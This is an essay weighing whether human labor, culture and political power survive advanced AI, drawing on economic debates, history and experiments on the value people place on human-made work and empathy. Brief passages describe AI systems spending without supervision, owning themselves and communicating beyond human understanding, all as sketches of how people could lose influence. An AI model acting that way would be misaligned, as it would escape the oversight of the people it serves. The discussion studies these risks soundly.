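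Imas uses Hubmer's study to argue that spending can shift toward human work even while the labor share falls. He cites billionaires' current spending as evidence that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy.

Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that this confuses two ways of getting richer. A billionaire has far more money than other people but chooses from the same goods, while people in the future will have both more money and goods that nobody has yet imagined. He compares an American who lives on $40,000 in 2026 with someone in medieval England who had forty times the average income then. The medieval household might have spent heavily on servants and minstrels because there was little else to buy, but its budget would be useless for predicting the American's. In Trammell's view, the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages,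 and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending. He takes Hubmer's study as further evidence that technology can outweigh both rising incomes and falling prices, although Hubmer does not describe his data in terms of new goods.

Imas agreed in his answer that AI will do more than make a fixed set of goods cheaper. He later went further and told Patel that labor's share would go to zero if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough and nothing similar happened among human services. By then the two men were mostly arguing about different periods. Imas wants to know where spending and jobs will go in rich countries as AI makes today's goods cheap. Today's rich are a reasonable guide to that, because most of what people will buy in the next few years already exists. But they are a poor guide to an economy full of later inventions, which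 AI may bring closer by speeding up research.

Billionaires also spend only a small part of their money on goods and services. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in shares of his company, Meta, which uses its money to build data centers.

### When machines buy from machines

Patel sees a further reason to suspect that the human share of the economy must keep shrinking. People buy some things from each other and some from machines, so part of their money always flows to the machine economy. Firms run by machines would buy factories, energy and research from one another, and would not pay for human services such as a barista's.

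The growing number of machines does not prove that the human share of the economy will shrink, as Patel himself realized. The world has trillions of times more transistors than it once did, yet the share of the economy that pays for computing has been falling, according to Patel's account of work by the economist Chad Jones. The value of each transistor fell faster than the number of transistors grew. Trammell offers a pessimistic version of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, in which the value of a given amount of computation halves every eighteen months. AI may have interrupted this decline. Patel notes that the H100, a chip for running AI, costs more to rent than it did three years ago because better models have made it more useful.

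Trade among machine firms also adds less to the economy than the total value of the sales, because national accounts count consumer goods and new investment but leave out the parts and services that firms use up in production. The machine economy therefore outgrows the human one only if somebody keeps wanting more machines. That could be an owner who would rather expand than spend, or an AI that owned itself. Imas says he has no reason to think such an AI would prefer to deal with humans. Patel adds that firms that reinvest all their profits will grow faster than firms whose owners spend them on dancers, and so will make up a growing share of the economy.

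### Falling share, rising wages

Workers could become better off even as their share of income shrinks. In Trammell's formula with new goods, a worker's pay buys one unit of machine-made goods whether K is 9 or 99, but at 99 she can choose from a much wider range of goods. Average income rises from 10 units to 100 as K grows, so her pay falls from a tenth of the average to a hundredth.

In the simplest models, wages rise even as the human share of the economy shrinks, because comparative advantage leaves room for gains from trade. Trammell compares human workers to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people on earth, although foreigners collect most of the world's income. *Resolving the automation paradox* similarly estimates that further automation in the present US economy would lower the labor share but raise average wages, though wages might fall in some sectors.

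But gains from trade require machine firms to find human workers worth employing. Patel doubts that they would once AI systems think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow. He and Trammell agree that a human in such a process could slow it down or spoil the result. Those workers would then depend on customers who want a human, and even that demand may not support a wage if better experiences fill the customers' time. Trammell compares the workers to horses. People still breed racehorses, but they breed far fewer horses than when they needed them for transport, because most would now be worth less than they cost to keep. He thinks wages could likewise fall for everyone except a few, such as exceptional musicians.

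## The case that such work would not give people much power

Suppose Imas is right and half of all adults still earn a good living as teachers, nurses, cooks and musicians long after machines can do everything else. Kulveit and colleagues would still expect those people to lose influence, because governments and companies could function without workers who are hired only because customers enjoy having a human do the work.

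### What governments needed people for

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations for labor, taxes and soldiers. A government that needs a motivated army, for example, has a reason to extend political rights. By contrast, a *rentier state*, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, depends less on its citizens' taxes and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

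Governments would still collect some tax on work that people buy because a human does it, but workers' influence as taxpayers depends on the labor share, the fraction of income paid as wages. If a government taxes all income at the same rate and wages make up 60 percent of income, wages supply 60 percent of its revenue. If wages fall to 5 percent of income, the government could lose all the tax on them and still collect 95 percent of its revenue. Imas expects the labor share to stay substantial, while Trammell expects it to vanish.

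Even a large labor share might overstate this influence. When workers walk out of a car factory that cannot run without them, the factory produces no cars and no profits to tax. But if a singer refuses to perform for the owner of an automated factory, the owner still has the money he would have paid her, and the government can tax him more heavily instead.

The human touch is even less useful in an army. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police restrain rulers because they can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Pianists cannot restrain rulers this way, so a preference for humans would preserve the restraint only if it applied to positions of authority. One commenter on Imas's essay predicted that freedom would be "long gone" once machines did the work of judges, central bankers and generals. Another replied that a government cannot be accountable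 if machines hold those jobs. If these posts matter as much as the commenters suggest, keeping a few thousand human judges and officers might protect the public more than keeping millions of human baristas.

People can also have power without working. Pensioners have no labor to withdraw, but politicians hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. So elections can protect people whose work the government does not need. But no democracy has yet governed a whole population whose work it did not need. Norway still needs most of its adults to work, and younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to draw them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections would continue while politicians relied on AI to decide which laws to pass, and that a government able to predict and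 prevent protests would lose little by ignoring voters.

### Strikes at power stations and recording studios

On May 15, 1974, the Ulster Workers' Council called a strike in Northern Ireland against a plan to give the Republic of Ireland a say in how the region was run. Power cuts began at seven that morning, and by lunchtime several factories had closed for lack of electricity, according to The Irish News. Two weeks later, the strike brought down the region's power-sharing government. Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, counts support from workers in electricity, gas and petrol distribution as a key factor, but he gives more weight to the Protestant community's deep sense of alienation and also blames the British government's chaotic response. Control of the power supply did not guarantee success, since most similar strikes achieved little, but it let a fairly small group of workers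 stop much of the economy within hours.

American musicians went on strike for much longer. In August 1942 their union stopped members from making records, to force the record companies to pay royalties into a fund for unemployed musicians. As University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes* recounts, the companies had stockpiled new recordings before the strike. They also reissued old ones, including one that became Frank Sinatra's first big hit, and hired singers to imitate the instruments. President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to the union asking it to give way, according to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*. The largest companies agreed to pay in the fall of 1944, and the fund still exists.

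The musicians won money from the companies that sold their work, but it took them two years. Performers still have this kind of leverage. In June 2026, American film and television actors approved a four-year contract that their leaders say protects them against synthetic actors made with AI (Dalton 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The studios had recently seen what a dispute could cost, because strikes by actors and writers disrupted the industry in 2023.

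A preference for humans could make some strikes more effective. If audiences refuse to watch synthetic actors, a studio cannot replace strikers with them. But it can still hire other people, and full automation would leave many people looking for work. A star whom nobody can replace would be in a much stronger position than an extra.

Nurses and teachers are better evidence for the optimists, because they work in the relational sector and have organized effectively. In 2018 striking teachers closed the public schools in every county of West Virginia and won a 5 percent raise. Part of their leverage came from the fact that schools look after children while parents work. If machines could teach the children and keep them safe, a strike would withdraw only the human contact. Parents could still go to work, though they might care enough about the lost contact to pressure their politicians.

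The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about the whole economy in his paper *We Won't Be Missed*. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, summarize his finding that AGI could make economic growth depend on more computing power instead of human labor. Fortune (2026) reported his work under a headline about jobs "not important enough to be automated". Someone could keep such a job for life and still have no bargaining power, because the rest of the economy would grow just as fast without her work.

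### A culture that flourishes and loses influence

Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture, which for them includes beliefs and customs as well as art. In their account of relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes more than ever but matters less. People have better tools for making music and films, but AI produces most of what they watch and hear, and AI systems choose what reaches them. Human artists might cater to AI audiences, much as people who post on social media now cater to recommendation algorithms. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this would obviously be bad in itself, but they worry that people already fall for addictive entertainment and harmful ideologies, and would be less able to change course.

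This future has been compared with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Indigenous artists combine traditional and modern methods, digital media spread Indigenous knowledge more widely, and connections between tribes have grown stronger. Yet Indigenous cultures have relatively little influence in their countries.

The comparison shows that a culture can produce admired work without having much influence, but it gives little evidence of how AI would bring this about. Indigenous nations lost their power through epidemics, war and the seizure of their land, and governments sent their children to boarding schools that tried to erase their languages. The artistic revival came afterwards, whereas human culture in the AI scenario would lose influence while it was flourishing, without any conquest. The revival is also uneven, since many Indigenous languages now have very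 few speakers.

Indigenous history also offers some support for the view that legal rights can give people power when the economy does not depend on their work. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Muscogee (Creek) Nation's reservation in Oklahoma still existed for purposes of federal criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it. The state lost the authority to prosecute many crimes there. But two years later, the court let the state prosecute some of them again. The Muscogee had a valuable right, but they relied on US courts to uphold it.

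Counting human artists would not reveal this kind of loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the most widely consumed material that people create. For the economy, they would track the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

### Depending on the tastes of the rich

Several readers of Imas's essay thought he had described a return to servitude. One feared that nearly everyone would end up as a servant or a sex worker. Another asked whether Taylor Swift was a servant, and said that secure property rights and regular elections would protect people. The first reader replied that the fear was about people whose whole job was something like writing a customer's name on a plastic cup by hand, not about service workers in general. An economic version of the objection, in a further comment, was that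 if only a few people can afford human services, everyone else has to compete to supply them, and sellers will far outnumber buyers.

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argue in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that if labor's share of income falls, most households will have less to spend on goods and services that cost more because a human provides them. The strongest demand would then come from rich people who want to display their status and from institutions that need a human to take responsibility. The people who gain from capital income would therefore fund this premium, and most other people could not afford it.

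McGurk and Khachaturov also suspect that this market would support few livelihoods. They warn of "a new idiom of subordination" in therapy, care and similar work, where customers would be paying for the worker's personality and attention. Many care workers are women, migrants or people on low incomes, who may not receive the premium even if customers pay it. They present all this as a conditional prediction, and say that collective action by workers, antitrust enforcement and public ownership of AI infrastructure, among other things, could prevent it.

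A worker's independence depends heavily on how many customers she has. A piano teacher who earns $40,000 a year from one rich family cannot risk offending them. If forty families each pay her $1,000, she can lose one and keep 97.5 percent of her income. Redistribution could create those forty customers without increasing total spending on lessons. If she also owned shares in the companies that run the machines, she would have something to live on when she turned a customer away.

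Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make people dependent on the government instead. A government needs its citizens to prosper when it relies on their taxes, but if they live on its payments, they depend on its goodwill. Shares are harder to take away than those payments, though their owners still rely on the government to enforce property rights.

### Servants in Victorian and Edwardian Britain

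Domestic service shows that a very large service occupation can have little power. *The Demand for Residential Domestic Service in the London of 1901* (Outram, 2017) reports that just under 1.7 million women and girls in England and Wales worked as servants in 1901. They made up about 40 percent of all women and girls with an occupation. Together with 124,000 men and boys, they outnumbered the workers in agriculture, in coal mining or in textiles.

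Most servants worked for middle-class households in towns, with one to three servants each, rather than for the very rich. Writers on household budgets typically put servants' wages at 5 to 10 percent of income. Outram studied the households of 492 London civil servants, which kept just under one live-in servant on average. Fifteen other households, which he excluded, had far more servants than a civil service salary would normally support, probably because they also had income from property. So capital income paid for the most lavish households, but people on salaries could also pay for a great deal of personal service. They could do so again only if AI left them with salaries or another income replaced those salaries.

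Employers of live-in servants were paying partly for human presence, and they told investigators at the time that they valued the servants' constant attendance. But much of the work was cleaning, cooking and carrying that no machine could yet do, so these servants were harder to do without than people hired only for company.

Even so, servants had little success in improving their conditions. The historian John Burnett, quoted by The Victorian Web, estimates that in the late nineteenth century they worked about 80 hours a week, compared with 56 for factory workers. Parliament did not limit their hours, and no Royal Commission investigated their work. Many were the only servant in the house, which made it hard to organize. Sixteen-hour days and close supervision by employers also kept many from attending meetings about votes for women, according to Cambridge Blog.

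Some servants did try to form a union. Kathlyn Oliver founded the Domestic Workers' Union in the spring of 1910 and wanted laws to secure shorter hours and better food and lodging, according to Spartacus Educational's *The Domestic Workers' Union of Great Britain*. The union did not last long, and the First World War disrupted it. Schwartz (2014) found in *What we think is needed is a union of domestics* that many people in both the labor and women's movements rejected the idea of organizing servants.

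Domestic service then declined slowly. In Britain, it employed 41 percent of the female workforce in 1891 and 24 percent in 1931, when there were still about 1.6 million servants, according to History & Policy's *Conditions in British domestic service* (2012). *Memories of a Working Woman* puts the share at 11 percent by 1951. Low pay was only part of the reason. *Domestic Servants in Dublin 1880-1920* concludes that servants there were better off than many comparable workers, and attributes the decline mainly to low status and lack of freedom. In Canada, demand stayed strong but too few women would take the work once they had other choices, according to *The Canadian Domestic Servant*. Todd argues in *Domestic Service and Class Relations in Britain, 1900-1950* that service changed more than it disappeared, as part-time cleaners replaced live-in maids.

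In Burnett's account, the public took an interest in servants only when they became scarce. Women gained more by leaving service for other jobs than by organizing. If machines took those other jobs, a servant could leave only if she had another income, such as one guaranteed by the state. Servants were also weak partly because no woman could vote in a British parliamentary election until 1918, a disadvantage future workers might not share.

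### Societies built on personal ties

Clara Collier argues in the Asterisk magazine essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* that people could lose freedom even if everyone were rich. In a society organized around jobs, a waitress or an accountant can win respect by doing her work well. Where respect depends on family and connections, people have to defend their place in the group, and the group polices how they behave.

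Her most extreme case is the French court at Versailles. The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, spent much of his life on disputes about rank, including whether magistrates could wear certain headgear in front of dukes. Nobles went to the theater to see who else was there and what they wore. The nobles did not need to work for a living, but they advanced by winning favor with people closer to the king.

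Collier finds a milder version in Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in a Midwestern city. Almost none of them had a paid job, and they spent much of their time raising money for institutions such as the opera and hospitals. About a third disliked this work but felt obliged to do it. One woman, who had married into one of the city's oldest families twenty years earlier, still called herself an outsider.

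The case most relevant to power is Boston's West End, a working-class Italian American neighborhood where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958. The residents spent their evenings with relatives and childhood friends, and boys who did too well at school risked bullying. When the city decided to demolish the neighborhood, the residents could not organize to stop it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead. Their close ties gave them company and support but no political strength. Gans thought their distrust was mostly a reasonable response to poverty, exploitative bosses and corrupt politicians, so the ties may not have been the main reason they failed to organize.

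Collier also cites Adam Smith, who thought that commerce had made true friendship easier. Once people could support themselves by their own work, they no longer needed friends and relatives in order to survive, and could choose friends they liked.

A market for human services need not resemble these societies. Courtiers all sought the favor of one king, whereas a nurse with a contract and many patients can be on bad terms with one of them and keep her job. The resemblance is closest where a few patrons pay for everything, so spreading income more widely would reduce it. But money alone may not be enough to make people independent, since Ostrander's women had plenty and still felt bound to do what their circle expected. Collier acknowledges that many people have lived happily in such societies, and writes that she would be relieved if a more relational world were the worst problem AI caused.

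## Do buyers pay more for human-made products?

Companies already sell stories, songs and pictures made by AI, so researchers can test whether people value human versions more. Some studies show people a poem, tell only half of them that AI wrote it, and compare the two groups' ratings. Others ask people how much they would pay, and a few sell something for real money.

Ratings, survey prices and actual payments can produce different results for the same poem. Rating a poem or naming a price in a survey costs nothing, so a reader who resents AI can mark the poem down in protest, and people may name the price they would like to think they would pay. Someone who has to pay may care more about whether she enjoys the poem than about who wrote it.

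### The same work under different labels

Most of the evidence comes from ratings. Researchers usually show everyone the same work and change only what they say about its origin, so a gap in the ratings reflects people's beliefs about who made it. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled 159 effects from earlier studies. Believing that AI was involved slightly worsened how viewers perceived a picture (16 effects from six studies) and how they felt about it (94 effects from 27 studies). It had a moderate effect on the meaning they found in it (49 effects from 26 studies).

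The size of the bias varied with people's age, the style of the art and the source of the images. De Rooij takes the age differences as a sign of a generational shift, and doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art because so much of the variation remained unexplained. If attitudes differ by generation, today's averages are a poor guide to what buyers will want in thirty years.

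The finding about meaning fits research by Rebecca Ponde de Leon and Mike White. Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* reports that art labeled as AI-generated inspired less awe in five studies. The researchers' explanation is that people reflect less on a picture, and look for less in it, when they think no human made it.

The largest project on creative writing is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 online experiments with more than 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. In the first, everyone read a poem by ChatGPT. Some were told that ChatGPT wrote it and others that a poet did, and all of them rated how good, creative and enjoyable it was from 1 to 7. Across the experiments, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent, according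 to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, which would take a poem from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

Raj and his colleagues tried to remove this penalty by swapping human characters for aliens, giving the AI a name and a gender, and having people read about the impressive abilities of machines beforehand, but none of these changes worked reliably. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that readers were just as harsh when told that a person had written the story with AI as a tool. The researchers tested this with both AI-written stories and prize-winning stories by human authors. The best explanation for the lower scores was that readers found the work less authentic.

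The penalty is persistent but small. Both groups read the same text, so the experiments measure how much the label matters when quality is equal. A reader might accept a 6 percent penalty for a story that was free or better in other ways. The experiments ended in mid-2024, and the researchers leave open whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes common.

Labels could make people think less of AI work or more of human work. MIT Sloan reports that Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found the second effect. People favored content they knew came from humans but did not mark down content they knew came from AI. If that is typical, unlabeled human work gains nothing from its origin, and human sellers will have to prove who made it.

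### What people say they would pay

Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Struggle Premium*, asked 70 people, mostly students, whether they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. About 73 percent said yes. But the question did not mention an amount, so the result doesn't show how much more they would pay, and respondents answered it after seeing works displayed with signs of the effort behind them.

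In research described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labeled AI-made 62 percent lower than art labeled human-made. The underlying paper, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023), also found that people gave more credit to an artist who had worked with AI if they had first considered art made by AI alone. So the spread of AI art could make human artists look better by contrast.

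Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, had 250 people rate art on a scale and another 102 choose between two works at a time. The choices revealed a preference for human art that the scale could miss. Ratings may therefore understate the preference of someone choosing between two prints in a shop. They may be a better guide to how people respond to a song in a playlist, where there is nothing to compare it with.

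A preference for human-made songs can be offset by the quality of AI songs. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people heard pop and electronic dance songs, some made by humans and some by AI. Only some of the listeners were told which was which. On average, listeners thought the AI songs were better. Learning that a song was AI-generated made them less eager to hear it again and less willing to pay for it, but mainly among pop listeners. In a separate experiment using only electronic dance music, the AI label did not lower people's evaluations.

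### Paying to finish a story

Economists often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to find out what people will really pay. A buyer states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her maximum, she buys the product at that price. Otherwise she doesn't buy it. Her best strategy is to state her true maximum. Suppose a game is worth 40 cents to her. If she says 20 cents, hoping for a bargain, and the computer draws 30, she misses a game she would have been glad to buy. If she says 60 and the computer draws 50, she pays 10 cents more than the game is worth to her.

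Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, used this method to compare ratings with payments. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, and gave it to 654 people. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to see the ending.

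Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit. The typical reader in that group gave it a lower rating than about 61 percent of those who thought Brown had written it did. But both groups offered around 18 cents on average, with a difference of only 0.2 cents, and were willing to do almost the same amount of typing. About 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Even among them, those who knew that AI had written the story offered about as much as those who thought Brown had.

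This could mean people do not act on their stated preference for human writers, but the rating gap was also too small to affect payments much. In the same data, readers whose overall rating was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how spread out the ratings were) offered about 4.8 cents more. The groups' ratings differed by 0.28 standard deviations, which would correspond to only about 1.3 cents, a difference that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

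The readers had also already begun the story and wanted to know how it ended, whereas many book buyers might never start a book with an AI label on the cover. The readers made their offers in private, and Abel and Johnson point out that people might pay more for human writing when others can see them do it.

People can like one product more than another without paying more for it, even when both are made by AI. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, asked 117 people to rate answers from four AI models and to bid for access to the models. The participants had consistent tastes in style, but how attractive they found the writing did not predict how much they bid.

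### Bidding for art prints

The best real-money evidence in favor of human work comes from an art print auction run by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel. They varied how much AI involvement they told bidders about and whether a print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but 21 percent to the value of an AI-generated one. This result is the basis for Imas's view that people see anything AI makes as easy to copy.

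These percentages measure how much bidders valued exclusivity, not how much more they would pay for human origin. If both kinds of print sold for $50 when there were many copies, a unique human-made print would sell for $72 and a unique AI-generated one for $60.50. Human origin would add $11.50 to the price of a one-off print and nothing to the price of a mass-produced one. The two kinds might not start at the same price, but the pattern suggests that a human premium would help a painter who sells originals more than an illustrator who sells thousands of copies.

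### A market for computer games

The strongest evidence against a premium comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, published in October 2026 as *Creative destruction*. They created a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants in three studies.

In the first, 296 people designed three games each. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Pong, and had three chances to tell an AI coding agent what to change. For comparison, the researchers gave an AI model the same kind of starting game and asked it to make the game more creative and fun. The model wrote one set of instructions for the same coding agent and could not test or improve the result.

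The participants then acted as customers, trying a new game and the plain one it came from. They stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game instead for at least a minute. The researchers used the random-price method and deducted the money from the participants' bonuses. Buyers in only half the market knew whether a participant had designed the game with AI or an AI had designed it alone.

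Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone, about 27 percent more than the 37 cents they offered for games designed by people. In the second study, 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators made games. In the third, 549 new buyers offered less for these games than for the AI's and rated the AI's as more creative. Before seeing the AI at work, the professionals had expected buyers to offer 17 cents more for their games than for the AI's, so creative workers' forecasts of demand for their work may be too hopeful.

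Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game did not clearly reduce the AI's lead, as it should have if they cared about human origin. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference well within what chance would produce. Buyers also did not offer more for a human's game when they knew its designer would receive the money. They had noticed the labels, since they later remembered them correctly for about 93 percent of games, and the buyers who weren't told had not worked out for themselves which games were human-made.

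These results don't rule out a premium. In the first study alone, disclosure cut the AI's lead from 11.8 cents to 7.5 cents, as a preference for humans would predict, though the drop could also be chance. Even the combined results are consistent with a premium of roughly 7 cents, or about a fifth of the price of a human-designed game. A premium of that size would be valuable, but it would barely offset the AI's lead in quality.

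A more serious limitation is that the human designers used AI too. An amateur typed about 60 words per game, and the coding agent did the rest. In the experiments by Raj and his colleagues, readers treated AI-assisted stories as harshly as fully AI-written ones, so buyers who dislike AI might have seen little difference between the two kinds of game. The result is good evidence on whether people will pay for a human to direct an AI, which is how many companies now work, but much weaker evidence on whether they would pay for a game that someone had programmed by hand over several months.

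The games were also small, and people played for about a minute without knowing anything about the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between makers and buyers might produce a preference that a label does not. They expect their findings to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music and books, where a few stars earn much of the money. On the other hand, the buyers in the first study had good reason to sympathize with human designers because they had just done the same job.

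### When AI images reached real markets

Experiments like these last only minutes, so it helps to look also at Pixiv, where artists had spent years building an audience. With more than 100 million registered users, Pixiv is the world's largest platform for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On October 3, 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI had produced about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of comics, because the generator struggled to keep a character consistent from one panel to the next.

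Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used comic artists as a comparison group to estimate what would have happened to illustrators without the generator. They excluded the fewer than 0.5 percent of established artists who used AI themselves. Illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent less work because of the generator's launch. Those who linked to commercial sites, for example to sell subscriptions, uploaded 14.3 percent less, and the drop was disproportionately large among the most prolific 1 percent.

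Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less, which matters because artists make money by turning people who like their free pictures into paying subscribers. Uploads and bookmarks both fell most in the franchises where AI images were most common. If viewers had cared strongly whether a person made a picture, a large number of AI pictures should not have drawn so much attention away from human ones.

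Still, most illustrators kept drawing. Kim and colleagues measured attention and output rather than prices, and viewing pictures on Pixiv is free. A fan who pays a particular artist every month might have continued paying while casual visitors stopped visiting. The generator was also an early one, so the figures come from a time when AI was much weaker than it is now.

Buyers on a commercial image marketplace appear to care even less about who made a picture. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a marketplace with over 3.2 million images and found that customers treated AI images as substitutes for human ones, while the market as a whole grew. Goldberg told Stanford GSB that a typical buyer might be a blogger who wants a picture for a post or a business that needs one for a pamphlet. Such buyers need to fill a space on a page, and they have little reason to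 pay for a photographer's involvement that their readers will never notice.

### Where a premium appears

Buyers' preference for human work seems to depend heavily on what the purchase is for. Marketing studies cited by Conlon and Schwardmann compared human work with that of factories and robots before generative AI. Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer found in 2015 that people were more attracted to products described as handmade, partly because these seemed to contain love. People were keener on handmade gifts for someone close to them, but not for a more distant acquaintance. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni reported in 2021 that the preference for human over robotic labor was stronger for symbolic purchases, which express something about the buyer. De Rooij's results fit this pattern, since an AI label did the most harm to a picture's meaning.

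Uniqueness also helps, judging by the art prints, and evidence of effort may too. Respondents in the survey by Sultana and colleagues most often picked videos of the creative process as a sign of the work that went into a piece. But showing how a piece was made also improved their opinion of AI-generated work, so human makers would not be the only ones to benefit.

A connection to a particular person may matter most to buyers, although no experiment using real money has yet tested this against other explanations. It would explain why an AI label put off pop listeners, who often follow individual singers, more than fans of electronic dance music, and why anonymous game designers earned no detectable premium.

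Yet buyers can value a person's name without giving that person any work. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) reports that adding an artist's name to the prompt for an AI image makes people like the image more and raises what they are willing to pay for products that carry it. A customer might pay extra for a mug because the picture on it imitates a favorite painter, but the painter did not make the picture and gets none of the money unless the law requires it or the seller chooses to share it.

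## Do people want human care and company when AI offers both?

Part of what a frightened patient wants from a nurse is her attention, whereas the owner of a print can enjoy it just as much if the artist never thinks of him. The nurse gets tired and has other people to think about, so when she sits down and listens, the patient can tell that he matters to her. An AI system gives up nothing by listening, so its attention may not mean the same to him, even if it says the right things.

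Yuan argues in *I–Thou, I–It, I–AI* that a relationship is real only if the other party can refuse. Travis Butterworth had considered himself married for three years to Lily Rose, a character in the companion app Replika, when the character began rejecting him in February 2023 because the company had made a business decision to remove erotic role play from the app. Butterworth was still heartbroken, which suggests that people can become deeply attached to a partner that cannot choose them.

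Paid care is not entirely a free choice either, since a therapist listens because she is paid. But she can still turn a client away, or stay ten minutes late because she is worried about him.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to win people over because it can readily supply limitless affection, patience and understanding, which most people cannot easily get from other humans. It can also offer therapy and mentoring on a scale that human providers cannot match. They think this abundance will attract people even while a single conversation with AI is worse than one with a person. Someone who is miserable at three in the morning, for example, often has no person to talk to.

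### The same message from a person and from a machine

Researchers have tested supportive messages with human and AI labels, as others have done with poems and pictures. In an early study, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but believing a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), the two effects canceled out when the labels were truthful, and people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

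Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 people in several countries. Participants shared an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI, but half of them believed it came from another participant. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants found the same reply less empathic when they thought it came from AI. Who they believed had written it made almost no difference when the reply showed only that the writer understood their feelings, but when it expressed shared feeling or concern, they rated it higher if they thought the writer was human. Participants seemed to accept that a machine can understand them but not that it cares about them.

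Many participants were also willing to wait for a human reply, in some cases for days, rather than get an AI reply at once, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Study: Even when responses are identical, people prefer human empathy over AI*. Some chose to wait just for a person to read what they had written, even though that person would not reply. This is strong evidence that people value human attention for its own sake, because a better-written answer could not have satisfied them. But willingness to wait is only a rough guide to willingness to pay, since someone who would wait days for a stranger's sympathy might not pay $20 for it.

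The penalty does not appear in every study. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate advice for a friend whose relationship was in trouble, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 for overall quality and human advice 3.58. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 when readers believed a human had written it and 3.91 when they believed AI had, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even when correctly labelled as AI, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice correctly labelled as human (3.91 against 3.64). A second experiment with 500 people gave broadly similar results.

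These readers were judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to care whether the writer was concerned about them. The researchers also excluded 288 people who misremembered their instructions, which suggests that many readers paid little attention to the label.

Most of these studies compare AI with amateurs, but professionals do not always do better. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) tested replies about verbal harassment and reports average scores for feeling heard of 5.43 after replies by AI, 4.39 after those by ordinary people and 4.15 after those by experts. The experts' replies may have been less supportive in tone. The measure captures how a person feels after one message, not how she is doing six months later, so a counselor who is right to be blunt will score badly on it.

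### Which one people choose

Customers usually know whether they are dealing with a human, and they can choose. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave 691 people in four studies repeated choices between a human reply and an AI reply, with honest labels. Participants chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, yet rated the AI replies they received as more empathic, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale in the second study. The gap was only 0.18 points in the third study, where the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some of them by trained crisis responders. People paid to provide care should resemble the writers of those selected replies more than the undergraduates who wrote the replies in the second study.

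People felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken effort, especially if a human had written it. This supports the idea that care is valuable because it takes effort to give. But participants also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as though the AI were a person, or may not have considered that empathy takes it no effort.

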